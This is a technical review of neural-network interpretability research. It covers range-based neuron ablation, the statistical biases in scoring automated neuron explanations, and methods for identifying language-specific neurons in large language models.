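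Repeating such tests for every unit would be expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automated measure whose predictions correlate well with human results. If it also works for moderate activations, researchers could test the rest of the range much more cheaply.

### Assigning concepts to ranges in language models

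Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their method, NeuronLens, assigns each concept a range of a neuron's activations instead of the whole neuron. As in the BERT study, a neuron is one number in a layer's output. A concept is usually a class of text, such as sports news. The range runs from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on that class. This covers nearly 99% of a normal distribution, and the activations for each class were close to normal.

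To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to stop a model from recognising one class without affecting the others. They selected the 30% (Llama) or 50% (GPT-2 and BERT) of neurons in the next-to-last layer with the largest average activations for that class, ignoring sign. They then set these neurons to zero, either always or only when the activation fell within the range.

| Model and type of text | Accuracy lost on target class: always zero | Zero within range | Accuracy lost on other classes: always zero | Zero within range |
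|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87 points | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 74 | 74 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 80 | 80 | 70 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

In GPT-2, using ranges did much less damage to other classes than always setting the neurons to zero, and almost as much damage to the target. Ranges also reduced the damage to other classes in Llama, but those classes still lost 48 to 66 points, so the intervention was far from precise. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes. Ranges also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 when the neurons were always zero.

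A range still binarizes activations, with two thresholds instead of one. It is also wide. If two classes have normally distributed activations with equal spread and means one standard deviation apart, the first class's range contains 93% of the second class's activations. If the means are two standard deviations apart, it still contains 69%.

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal in their summary, but in Llama, classes overlapped by more than half in 48% of comparisons for encyclopedia text, 56% for news and 76% for emotions. In BERT, the figure for encyclopedia text was only 8%. They acknowledge elsewhere that the method cannot fully separate concepts. Some of the benefit may also come simply from zeroing fewer activations, which should do less damage whichever ones a researcher spares. Zeroing an equal number of activations at random would be a useful comparison.

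Haider and colleagues also tried a graded version. It sets an activation at the centre of the range to zero and suppresses others less the further they are from it, down to half at the edges. This raised Llama's perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, went further and suppressed each activation x in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept:

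new activation = x × (1 − f(x) / sum of the densities of all concepts at x),

where f is the density of the target concept's activations. This raised perplexity less than any other method they tested, although they kept the same outer cuts at 2.5 standard deviations, where density estimates become unreliable.

The choice between graded and all-or-nothing suppression changed the conclusion about SAEs. With graded suppression, removing concepts worked better on SAE features than on the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With all-or-nothing suppression, which sets whole units to zero, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40, so a researcher who tried only this method would have seen no advantage in using an SAE.

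Haider and colleagues found that ranges helped with SAE features too. In one SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B, always zeroing the selected features raised perplexity by 9.5, while zeroing them only when their values fell within the range raised it by 1.0. But a range can miss the strongest activations of a feature that is usually zero. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of a concept's texts, with active values averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the calculation includes the zeros, the range ends at 0.95, so the intervention removes the weaker active values but leaves the strongest ones, which are more than half of the total.

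### Recent work on language models and SAE features

Two 2026 papers support looking beyond a unit's strongest activations, though they test different things from Top Impact. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) divide a language-model neuron's activations into several groups by meaning and revise each explanation using the neuron's actual responses. The revised explanations correlate better with activation than those written in a single pass. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most active components are increasingly not the ones driving the classification, and can even work against the correct class.

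The effect of an SAE feature can also vary with context. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many texts and compared the changes in the model's output. Few features changed the output in a consistent direction. If the direction varies, a feature's activation strength isn't enough to predict its effect.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that removing a feature that responds mainly to one token significantly reduced the model's score for that token in all eight combinations of model and SAE. This result is an average over every position where the feature was active, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from the feature's strongest activations.

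## Scoring explanations on top and random examples

Oikarinen and Weng used explanations of ResNet-50 units to predict the units' activations. This kind of test evaluates an explanation across the full range of activation only if the inputs cover that range. The usual test for language models covers it unevenly because it uses top-and-random sampling, in which half of the inputs are the unit's strongest examples and half are random.

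### From a neuron to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. It has four steps:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short explanation.
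3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and ask it to predict the activation at every token of ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random.
4. Pool the tokens from all ten excerpts and compute the correlation between predicted and real activations.

The correlation is the explanation's score. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and that those scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than explaining all of the neuron's behavior.

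Binarizing the activations in step 2 seems to do no harm. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) compared two prompts that both put brackets around the most active tokens and listed them after the text. One prompt also included their activation values. When GPT-3.5 explained randomly chosen neurons, the average score was 0.124 without the values and 0.109 with them. With GPT-4, the difference was too small to matter. This may be partly because describing weaker activations adds little to a score that concentrates on strong ones.

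Scoring includes top excerpts because a small random sample would probably miss the strong activations of all but the most common features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which scored SAE features on the same mixture with a total of 640 tokens per feature, gives this reason and says that random excerpts would be preferable in a large enough sample. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 640 tokens would include an active token only about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of samples, every activation would be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

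### What the mixture does to a correlation

Adding top examples increases the spread of the activations, which inflates correlations by an amount we can calculate with the formula for extreme groups. Suppose half the sample comes from the top 0.2% of activations and the rest is random. If activations are normally distributed, the top 0.2% average 3.17 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the whole sample is 1.75 times that of the population. A true correlation of 0.20 then appears as 0.34.

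Skewed activations make the inflation worse. If they follow an exponential distribution, the same sampling increases the spread 3.3 times.

| True correlation | In the sample, normal activations | In the sample, exponential activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Two neurons with equally good explanations can therefore get very different scores because one neuron's activations have a longer tail. These figures apply when researchers sample individual activations. Bills and colleagues sampled whole excerpts, and a top excerpt can also contain many weakly activating tokens, so their scores were probably inflated less.

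Because the test pools tokens from different excerpts, a simulator can also score well without knowing which words activate the neuron. If the explanation is "cooking" and the top excerpts are all recipes, predicting a high value for every word in a recipe produces a positive correlation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two sources of credit. Let r_w be the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b the correlation between the excerpts' averages. Let η² be the share of the variance in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² the same share for the predictions. Then

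score = r_w × √((1 − η²)(1 − η̂²)) + r_b × η × η̂.

A simulator that predicted each excerpt's true average at every token would have r_b and η̂ equal to 1, so its score would be η. Across 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen found that η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. Even a rule that predicts 1 throughout the five top excerpts and 0 elsewhere averaged 0.227, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Both rules use information that GPT-4 did not have, so they are not real competitors, but they show that recognising the top excerpts is enough to score higher on average than GPT-4 did.

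Some units get nearly all of their score from the difference between top and random excerpts. A LessWrong post, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reports that many directions in a language model had a high correlation when top and random excerpts were combined, but a low or zero correlation within an excerpt.

Chen accepts that the scores give credit for recognising excerpts, because an explanation that names the right context deserves some credit. The scores also depend on the explanation. When Chen used another model, Jev, to make the predictions, the scores averaged 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with explanations shuffled among neurons. Reporting r_w next to the total would show whether an explanation also identifies the right words.

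### Explanations that are too broad

For any one neuron, inflation alone would not change which explanation scores best, because the formula preserves the order of the correlations. Top-and-random sampling can still favour a wrong explanation, because it leaves out most of the inputs that could show it is wrong.

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", and the explanation is just "the word stop". All the top excerpts contain "don't stop", and the five random ones probably don't contain "stop" at all, so nothing in the sample contradicts the explanation. Bills and colleagues found a "don't stop" neuron, and one team member noticed that the explanations tended to be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops similar scoring methods, calls random counterexamples a weak test of precision and expects the problem to grow as SAE features become more specific.

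Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured the effect on the best explanations. About 1,700 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, and they drew 300 of these at random. For each neuron they wrote sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and searched a large corpus for other words that activated the neuron. They then computed three figures:

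- Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. It averaged 0.64.
- Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation. It averaged 0.50.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It averaged 0.56.

One neuron's explanation was "days of the week". The neuron responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it responded to a sentence about Philadelphia.

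These figures depend on the activation threshold, which Huang and colleagues set at zero, counting anything above it as active. An explanation that describes only strong activations loses recall for every weak one it misses. But when they repeated the test with a linear classifier fitted to each neuron's activation, which amounts to choosing the threshold from data, the average F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. The zero threshold is therefore probably not the main problem.

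They also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score. This is weaker evidence than it seems because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and restricting the range this much shrinks any correlation. The result suggests that a score of 0.95 is no more trustworthy than one of 0.80, but not that the score fails to separate good explanations from bad ones across all neurons.

A simple calculation shows why the sample misses overly broad explanations. A binary unit might be on for exactly the 0.2% of inputs that contain a concept. We can compare the correct explanation with one that covers only half of those inputs and another that covers all of them plus an equal number of random wrong ones.

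| Inputs used for the score | Correct explanation | Covers half of the right inputs | Covers twice as many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 25 top and 25 random | 1 | 0.58 | 1 in 95% of samples |

The wrongly covered inputs make up 0.2% of the collection, so a sample of 25 random inputs has only a 5% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 random inputs. Reweighting the sample can correct the inflated correlation, but it cannot add missing counterexamples.

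### Two tests for a scoring formula

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests that any scoring formula should pass. Both start from the correct concept labels for a unit:

- The missing labels test deletes each label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad.

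The score should go down in both cases. They put each score on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted how often it dropped by more than 0.001. A formula passes if the score drops by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

They tested 18 formulas. The table shows the results on real units for 12 of them, along with their scores from the earlier ranking test on units with known roles.

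| Formula | Activations | Score drops, missing labels | Score drops, extra labels | Ranking, known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Graded | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | Graded | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Binarized | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | Binarized | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | Binarized | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Precision | Binarized | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
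| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Binarized | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | Binarized | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Difference in average activation | Graded | 60% | 99% | 0.695 |
| Recall | Binarized | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Graded | 88% | 60% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | Ranks | 64% | 49% | 0.085 |

Only the first five formulas pass. Correlation is the best when computed on the whole collection, but with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, it often fails to detect extra labels. On that sample, it ranks explanations about as well as recall does, which makes sense because recall uses only active inputs. Asking people whether an explanation fits a unit's top examples also amounts to measuring recall. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues criticise crowdsourced tests for this reason in *Beyond Top Activations*.

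Sample size may account for part of the gap between 0.877 and 0.661. The top-and-random version uses 50 inputs per unit, so its scores would be noisier than those from a whole collection even if the sampling were unbiased. A comparison with larger top-and-random samples would separate the effect of sample size from that of bias. But researchers who can use only 50 inputs would not do better by choosing them all at random, because most such samples would contain no strong activations for a rare unit.

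The results do not show that binarizing activations makes a formula unreliable. Excluding the two top-and-random versions, three of the ten formulas that binarize activations pass, and so do two of the six that use graded or ranked activations. For the area under the precision-recall curve, the version that binarizes activations scores 0.841 at ranking explanations, and the version that keeps them graded scores 0.690.

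Rarity explains the failures much better. Suppose a concept appears in 0.05% of inputs and a unit matches it exactly. Doubling the number of positive labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 but accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the correct answer for nearly every input is still "no". In the simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, every formula except recall detected extra labels when the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. Most failures appeared when units were active less often, which is normal for SAE features.

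The limit of 0.001 is itself a threshold. Accuracy does fall in this example, and with perfect labels even a fall of 0.0005 would rank the two explanations correctly. But errors in real labels can easily outweigh such a small difference, and the lower ranking scores of AUC and accuracy suggest that this problem occurs in practice.

Most units with known roles are outputs of a classifier or similar, which training pushes towards a single concept, so the ranking scores may not apply to a hidden neuron with several meanings. The tests also cover hidden neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with a real broader category, such as "animal" for "dog".

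An easy test can make a poor formula look sound. *CoSy* (2024) scores explanations by generating images of a concept and comparing the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary images. It gave high scores to the correct explanations of 50 output neurons and low scores to randomly chosen ones. But "dog" is much easier to tell from an unrelated concept than from "animal" or "poodle". One of the formulas used with generated images, the difference in average activation, fails the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that insensitivity to missing labels is useful with generated images, because some of the ordinary images will contain the concept without a label. However, it also biases the scores towards explanations that are too narrow.

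### Yes-or-no questions and mismatched cuts

Many SAE studies now score explanations by asking a language model yes-or-no questions instead of having it predict activations. In detection, the model reads an explanation and decides whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Fuzzing requires an activation cutoff to determine which tokens to mark.

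Chen found that the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia use two different activation thresholds to decide how many tokens to mark. In texts that activate the feature, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In the other texts, it marks random tokens, as many as there are active tokens in an average activating text, including weakly active ones. Because the second count includes these weak activations, texts that don't activate the feature have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in texts that do.

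This difference can reveal the answer without the explanation. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that was given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, and only counted marks, was right 97% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models, which read the explanations, were right 84% of the time and don't seem to have used the difference in marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of a Llama model that had produced some of the stored answers changed by only 0.1 points. The mismatch makes a high fuzzing score hard to interpret, but Chen found no evidence that it had caused features or SAEs to be ranked incorrectly.

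### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

A score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, measures this dependence by varying one choice at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanation, or the explanation's wording. It scores about 250 SAE features from each of the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using simulation (the method of Bills and colleagues), detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's highest activations fall on texts that fit the explanation.

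They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the choice changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one choice does not help predict its score under another. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
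|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and purity scores are highly unstable across random draws of examples, although the draw should not matter. The ten best features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another, except when scored by fuzzing. The effect of the corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature may actually behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, and this explanation is less convincing there because both are broad collections of mostly web text.

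The researchers also compared different kinds of SAE and divided the variance in scores among all these sources. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the kind of SAE for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% on Pythia and 62% on Apertus. The kind of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. The researchers treat these shares as approximate because they did not test every combination of choices and used only one scoring model.

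SAEs can still be compared when the kind of SAE accounts for only a small share of the variance in scores. If that share is 7%, the averages for different kinds typically vary by √0.07, or 0.26, of a single score's standard deviation. The average of 250 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.06 standard deviations, so such a difference would usually be visible. The more serious obstacle is that different scoring methods give different answers about which SAE is better. The largest difference on Pythia, between a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, was 0.44 standard deviations under simulation and 0.01 under fuzzing.

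Sampling noise is most harmful when researchers select individual units by score, because a cutoff favours units that scored high by chance. Lee and colleagues took neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 and had GPT-4 explain them again with the original prompt. The new explanations scored 0.23 on average. Their simulator was weaker than the original one, which probably explains part of the drop, but chance in the first scores must explain some of it too. Scoring the selected units again on newly drawn examples removes this bias.

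## Language-specific neurons defined by positive activation

Researchers also use cutoffs to decide which neurons serve a particular purpose. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo et al., 2024) reported that a language model's ability in French or Chinese depends mostly on a small set of neurons. The paper introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to find these neurons, using only whether each activation is above zero. Several teams have since used LAPE on newer models, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) applied it to SAE features.

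### Three cuts in one method

In Llama models, each of these neurons applies SiLU, a smooth function, to its summed inputs instead of ReLU. Large positive sums pass through almost unchanged. Negative sums become small negative values, never lower than about −0.28, which preserve some of the differences between those sums.

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. For each neuron, LAPE then works as follows:

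1. For each language, find the share p of tokens on which the activation is above zero.
2. Divide each share by the sum of all the shares, so that the results, q, add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ q ln q. It is 0 if the neuron is positive in only one language, and highest if it is positive equally often in all of them.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assign each to the languages in which p exceeds a minimum.

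The minimum is the 95th percentile of all the shares, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2 model. LAPE therefore applies three cutoffs, at zero, the 95th percentile and the lowest 1%.

The 95th-percentile cut removes neurons that are rarely positive, but it can also remove highly selective ones. A neuron that is positive on 20% of French tokens and never in any other language has the lowest possible entropy but fails this test. The 1% cut fixes in advance how many neurons LAPE selects. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons of this type, so LAPE returns 4,587 of them, regardless of how many actually favour one language.

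Setting a language's neurons to zero mostly harmed performance in that language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of answers to Chinese questions from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effect was less specific for related languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as zeroing the French ones did (2.50).

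Tang and colleagues also tried a graded version that replaces the share of positive activations with the average activation. It did worse, because ablating the neurons it selected for one language did more damage to other languages. This is some evidence for thresholding at zero, but averages fit poorly in an entropy formula because they can be negative, while the formula needs positive shares. Averages also contain no information about how much the activations vary.

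### What the sign of an activation leaves out

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 in English and 4 in French, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. It is positive on almost every token, so q is 0.5 for each language and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two languages. LAPE would rank this neuron among the least language-specific. But if the activations are normally distributed in each language, a threshold of 3 would correctly classify more than 99.9% of tokens as English or French.

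Differences among negative values disappear too, and most values are negative. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of −0.26 and a 75th percentile of −0.05 for English text in Llama 3.1. (Some of the reported values are too low to be SiLU outputs, so they are probably SiLU inputs, which have the same sign as the outputs.) LAPE therefore puts about three-quarters of all activations in a single "off" class.

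LAPE can also miss a neuron that has two clear states. If a neuron is always positive in six languages and never in English, its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages. The miss comes from the entropy formula, which favors neurons active in few languages over those inactive in only one. The cut at zero doesn't cause it, since the binarized data still separate English from the other languages perfectly.

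*On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems. It uses the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well a neuron's graded activation separates one language from the others, and keeps both the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) instead uses the correlation ratio, a single number that covers both positive and negative associations.

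### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a neuron's activations across their full range. For each pair of languages, it computes the overlap coefficient,

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv,

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the activation v in the two languages. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and completely separate ones have an overlap of 0.

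The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between any two languages in different groups is as small as possible. If this largest overlap is below a threshold, the method keeps the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. The researchers call it a single-language neuron if that group contains one language and a multi-language neuron otherwise.

This method doesn't threshold activations, but it still needs a threshold to select neurons. The researchers set it at the lowest 1% of overlap values, which came to 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. For two normal distributions with equal spread, an overlap of 0.40 means that their averages are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. That is enough to tell which of the two languages a token comes from 80% of the time.

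The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B with the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used for LLaMA-2: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. In Llama, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons, Shimao Zhang and colleagues' variant of LAPE selected 1,814, and the overlap method selected 2,972 single-language neurons.

To measure how much each language depends on its neurons, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages, a step called mean-patching, and recorded the increase in the model's loss per token on text in the target language. Per neuron, patching the overlap method's selection raised the loss 4.9 times as much as patching LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. It raised the loss about three times as much as patching the variant's selection on both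 datasets.

Accuracy on real tasks also fell further with the overlap method. On a reading comprehension test, mean-patching a language's neurons lowered Llama's accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 percentage points with the overlap method and 2.8 with LAPE. On school maths problems, accuracy fell by 9.4 and 7.0 points respectively. Accuracy in the other languages hardly changed.

### How the ablation method affects the comparison

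Tang and colleagues set neurons to zero, and the new study reports results for both interventions. The damage columns show the increase in per-token loss on Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | Neurons: LAPE | Neurons: overlap | Mean-patching: LAPE | Mean-patching: overlap | Zero: LAPE | Zero: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.00 | 1.47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
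| French | 822 | 780 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.92 | 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 2.17 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Average | – | – | 0.57 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The overlap method's neurons do more damage per neuron than LAPE's under both interventions, but how much more depends on the intervention and on how the damage is averaged. With mean-patching, the overlap method's neurons do twice as much damage as LAPE's on average, although there are fewer of them, and 4.9 times as much per neuron. With zeroing, LAPE's neurons do slightly more damage in total, and the per-neuron ratio falls to 2.4. Both per-neuron ratios average the damage per neuron over the languages, so a small set such as the 188 English neurons counts as much as a set of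 900. Dividing the total damage by the total number of neurons instead gives ratios of 3.3 for mean-patching and 1.4 for zeroing.

Damage per neuron also depends on how many neurons the researchers patch at once. The overlap method selected 989 neurons that LAPE also selected and 1,983 that LAPE did not. Mean-patching these groups separately raised the loss by 0.27 and 0.30, but patching them together raised it by 1.20. It is fairer to compare the methods using the same number of neurons, as the researchers did for selectivity, the damage to the target languages divided by the damage to the others. The overlap method, which in this test included multi-language neurons, scored 4 to 8 times as high as LAPE in Llama, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times as high as the LAPE variant.

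Mean-patching could also favour the overlap method because the method selects the neurons whose activations differ most between languages, and mean-patching moves each neuron by that difference. To check whether the size of the move explains the damage, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by only 0.013, compared with 1.20 for the selected neurons, so the choice of neurons clearly matters. However, the control does not match the absolute size of the moves, because a random neuron that normally varies little moves only a short distance.

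### English neurons that are quiet in English

The two interventions differ most for English. LAPE identified 61 English neurons, and removing them had almost no effect. Tang and colleagues had also found few English neurons in LLaMA-2 and suggested that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer neurons for it. The overlap method found 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and mean-patching them raised the loss by 1.47, so the model gave the correct next token less than a quarter of its former probability on average.

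About 70% of these neurons have a negative average on English text. Across all 188, the average activation is 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages. Setting them to zero therefore leaves them close to their usual English values, which explains why zeroing had almost no effect. Mean-patching raises most of them to the level they have in other languages.

The model can still process English when zeroing removes these neurons' activations, but it gets much worse when mean-patching makes them falsely signal another language. Calling many of them "non-English" neurons would be just as accurate. The method labels them English only because it names a neuron after the smaller group of languages.

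A steering experiment supports this reading. The researchers tried to make the model switch from English to another language. They set its English neurons to their average activations in other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average activations in that language. When they used the English neurons with negative averages, the output was in the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive ones and 1% for LAPE's neurons. Switches into English succeeded 97% of the time with LAPE's neurons and 71% with the negative ones. The neurons that seem to control English therefore depend on the direction of the switch.

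The Spanish result is harder to explain. Mean-patching did eleven times as much damage as zeroing. The Spanish neurons average −0.01 in other languages, so the two interventions should be nearly the same for a typical neuron. The extra damage probably comes from a few unusual neurons, or from many small differences that add up.

### Is zero an "off" state?

Mondal and colleagues question whether zero means "off", because negative activations can carry information and setting activations to zero doesn't necessarily deactivate a neuron. They propose counting how often an activation exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold instead. As printed, their formula compares each neuron with its own 90th percentile in the same language. Every neuron exceeds that threshold 10% of the time, so the formula can't rank neurons. Their description mentions the overall distribution of activations, and a threshold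 based on that would make more sense.

This rule selected largely different neurons from LAPE. This is unsurprising because the rule ranks neurons separately for each language, so a neuron that is strongly active in all languages could rank highly for each one.

Mondal and colleagues tested whether either selection was useful by training Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English and evaluating them in other languages. During evaluation, they replaced the activation of each of the target language's neurons with its average, its 90th percentile, zero or its 10th percentile. None of these values gave consistent improvements with either selection, and fine-tuning the selected neurons also did not help.

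They also report that zeroing did less harm than the 10th percentile. Averaging their question-answering results over Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese shows that this depends on the selection:

| Model and selection | Exact answers, no change | Set to zero | Set to 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | 45% | 29% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 90th percentile | 45% | 45% | 39% |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | 41% | 16% | 24% |
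| Mistral Nemo, 90th percentile | 41% | 40% | 0% |

Setting the neurons selected by the 90th-percentile rule to zero did almost no harm, while setting them to their 10th percentile did more. Zeroing LAPE's neurons was very harmful, and in Mistral Nemo it was worse than setting them to their 10th percentile. LAPE selects neurons that are usually positive in their language, so zero is an unusual value for them, whereas zeroing a neuron that is normally negative increases its value.

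*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) provides better evidence against treating negative values as "off". The researchers selected the neurons in each layer whose pre-activation sums had the least bell-shaped distribution, then set only the negative sums to zero. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. Changing 1% sharply reduced accuracy on grammar tests. The same change to random neurons had far less effect, so zero may still be an adequate "off" value for most individual neurons.

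The results also depend on where researchers measure the activation. In Llama models, the network multiplies each neuron's SiLU output by a second number before passing it on. This product is positive about 50% of the time in every layer, so its sign is a weak indicator of the language. When the distribution-aware study selected neurons using the product, LAPE lost 74% to 80% of its selectivity on Wikipedia text, depending on the model, and the overlap method lost 29% to 37%.

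The failure to improve other languages may be due more to the intervention than to the selection of neurons. Replacing activations with a fixed value erases their variation from token to token. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) kept LAPE's selection but added a language's average activation to the existing values. Llama 3.1 then answered in the chosen language 55% of the time, compared with 43% when the values were replaced. The paper also reports modest gains or neutral effects for most language pairs on tasks such as translation and question answering. It used more languages than Mondal and colleagues did and no fine-tuning, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the intervention.

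### Which neurons, and how many

Some neurons matter much more for one language than for others. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean-patching the overlap method's single-language neurons raised the loss by 1.20 in the target language and 0.006 in the others. The same pattern appeared in models from several developers, including a 70-billion-parameter model. LAPE's neurons also showed it, though less cleanly, so this part of the original finding does not depend on binarizing.

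Which neurons are language-specific is much less certain. Only 22% of the neurons LAPE selected in Llama are also in the overlap method's single-language set. Some disagreement is inevitable, because with such an extreme cutoff, even small errors in the scores change much of the selection. But the neurons that only LAPE selected also had less effect on the loss. Mean-patching all 3,598 of them raised it by 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the 989 shared neurons.

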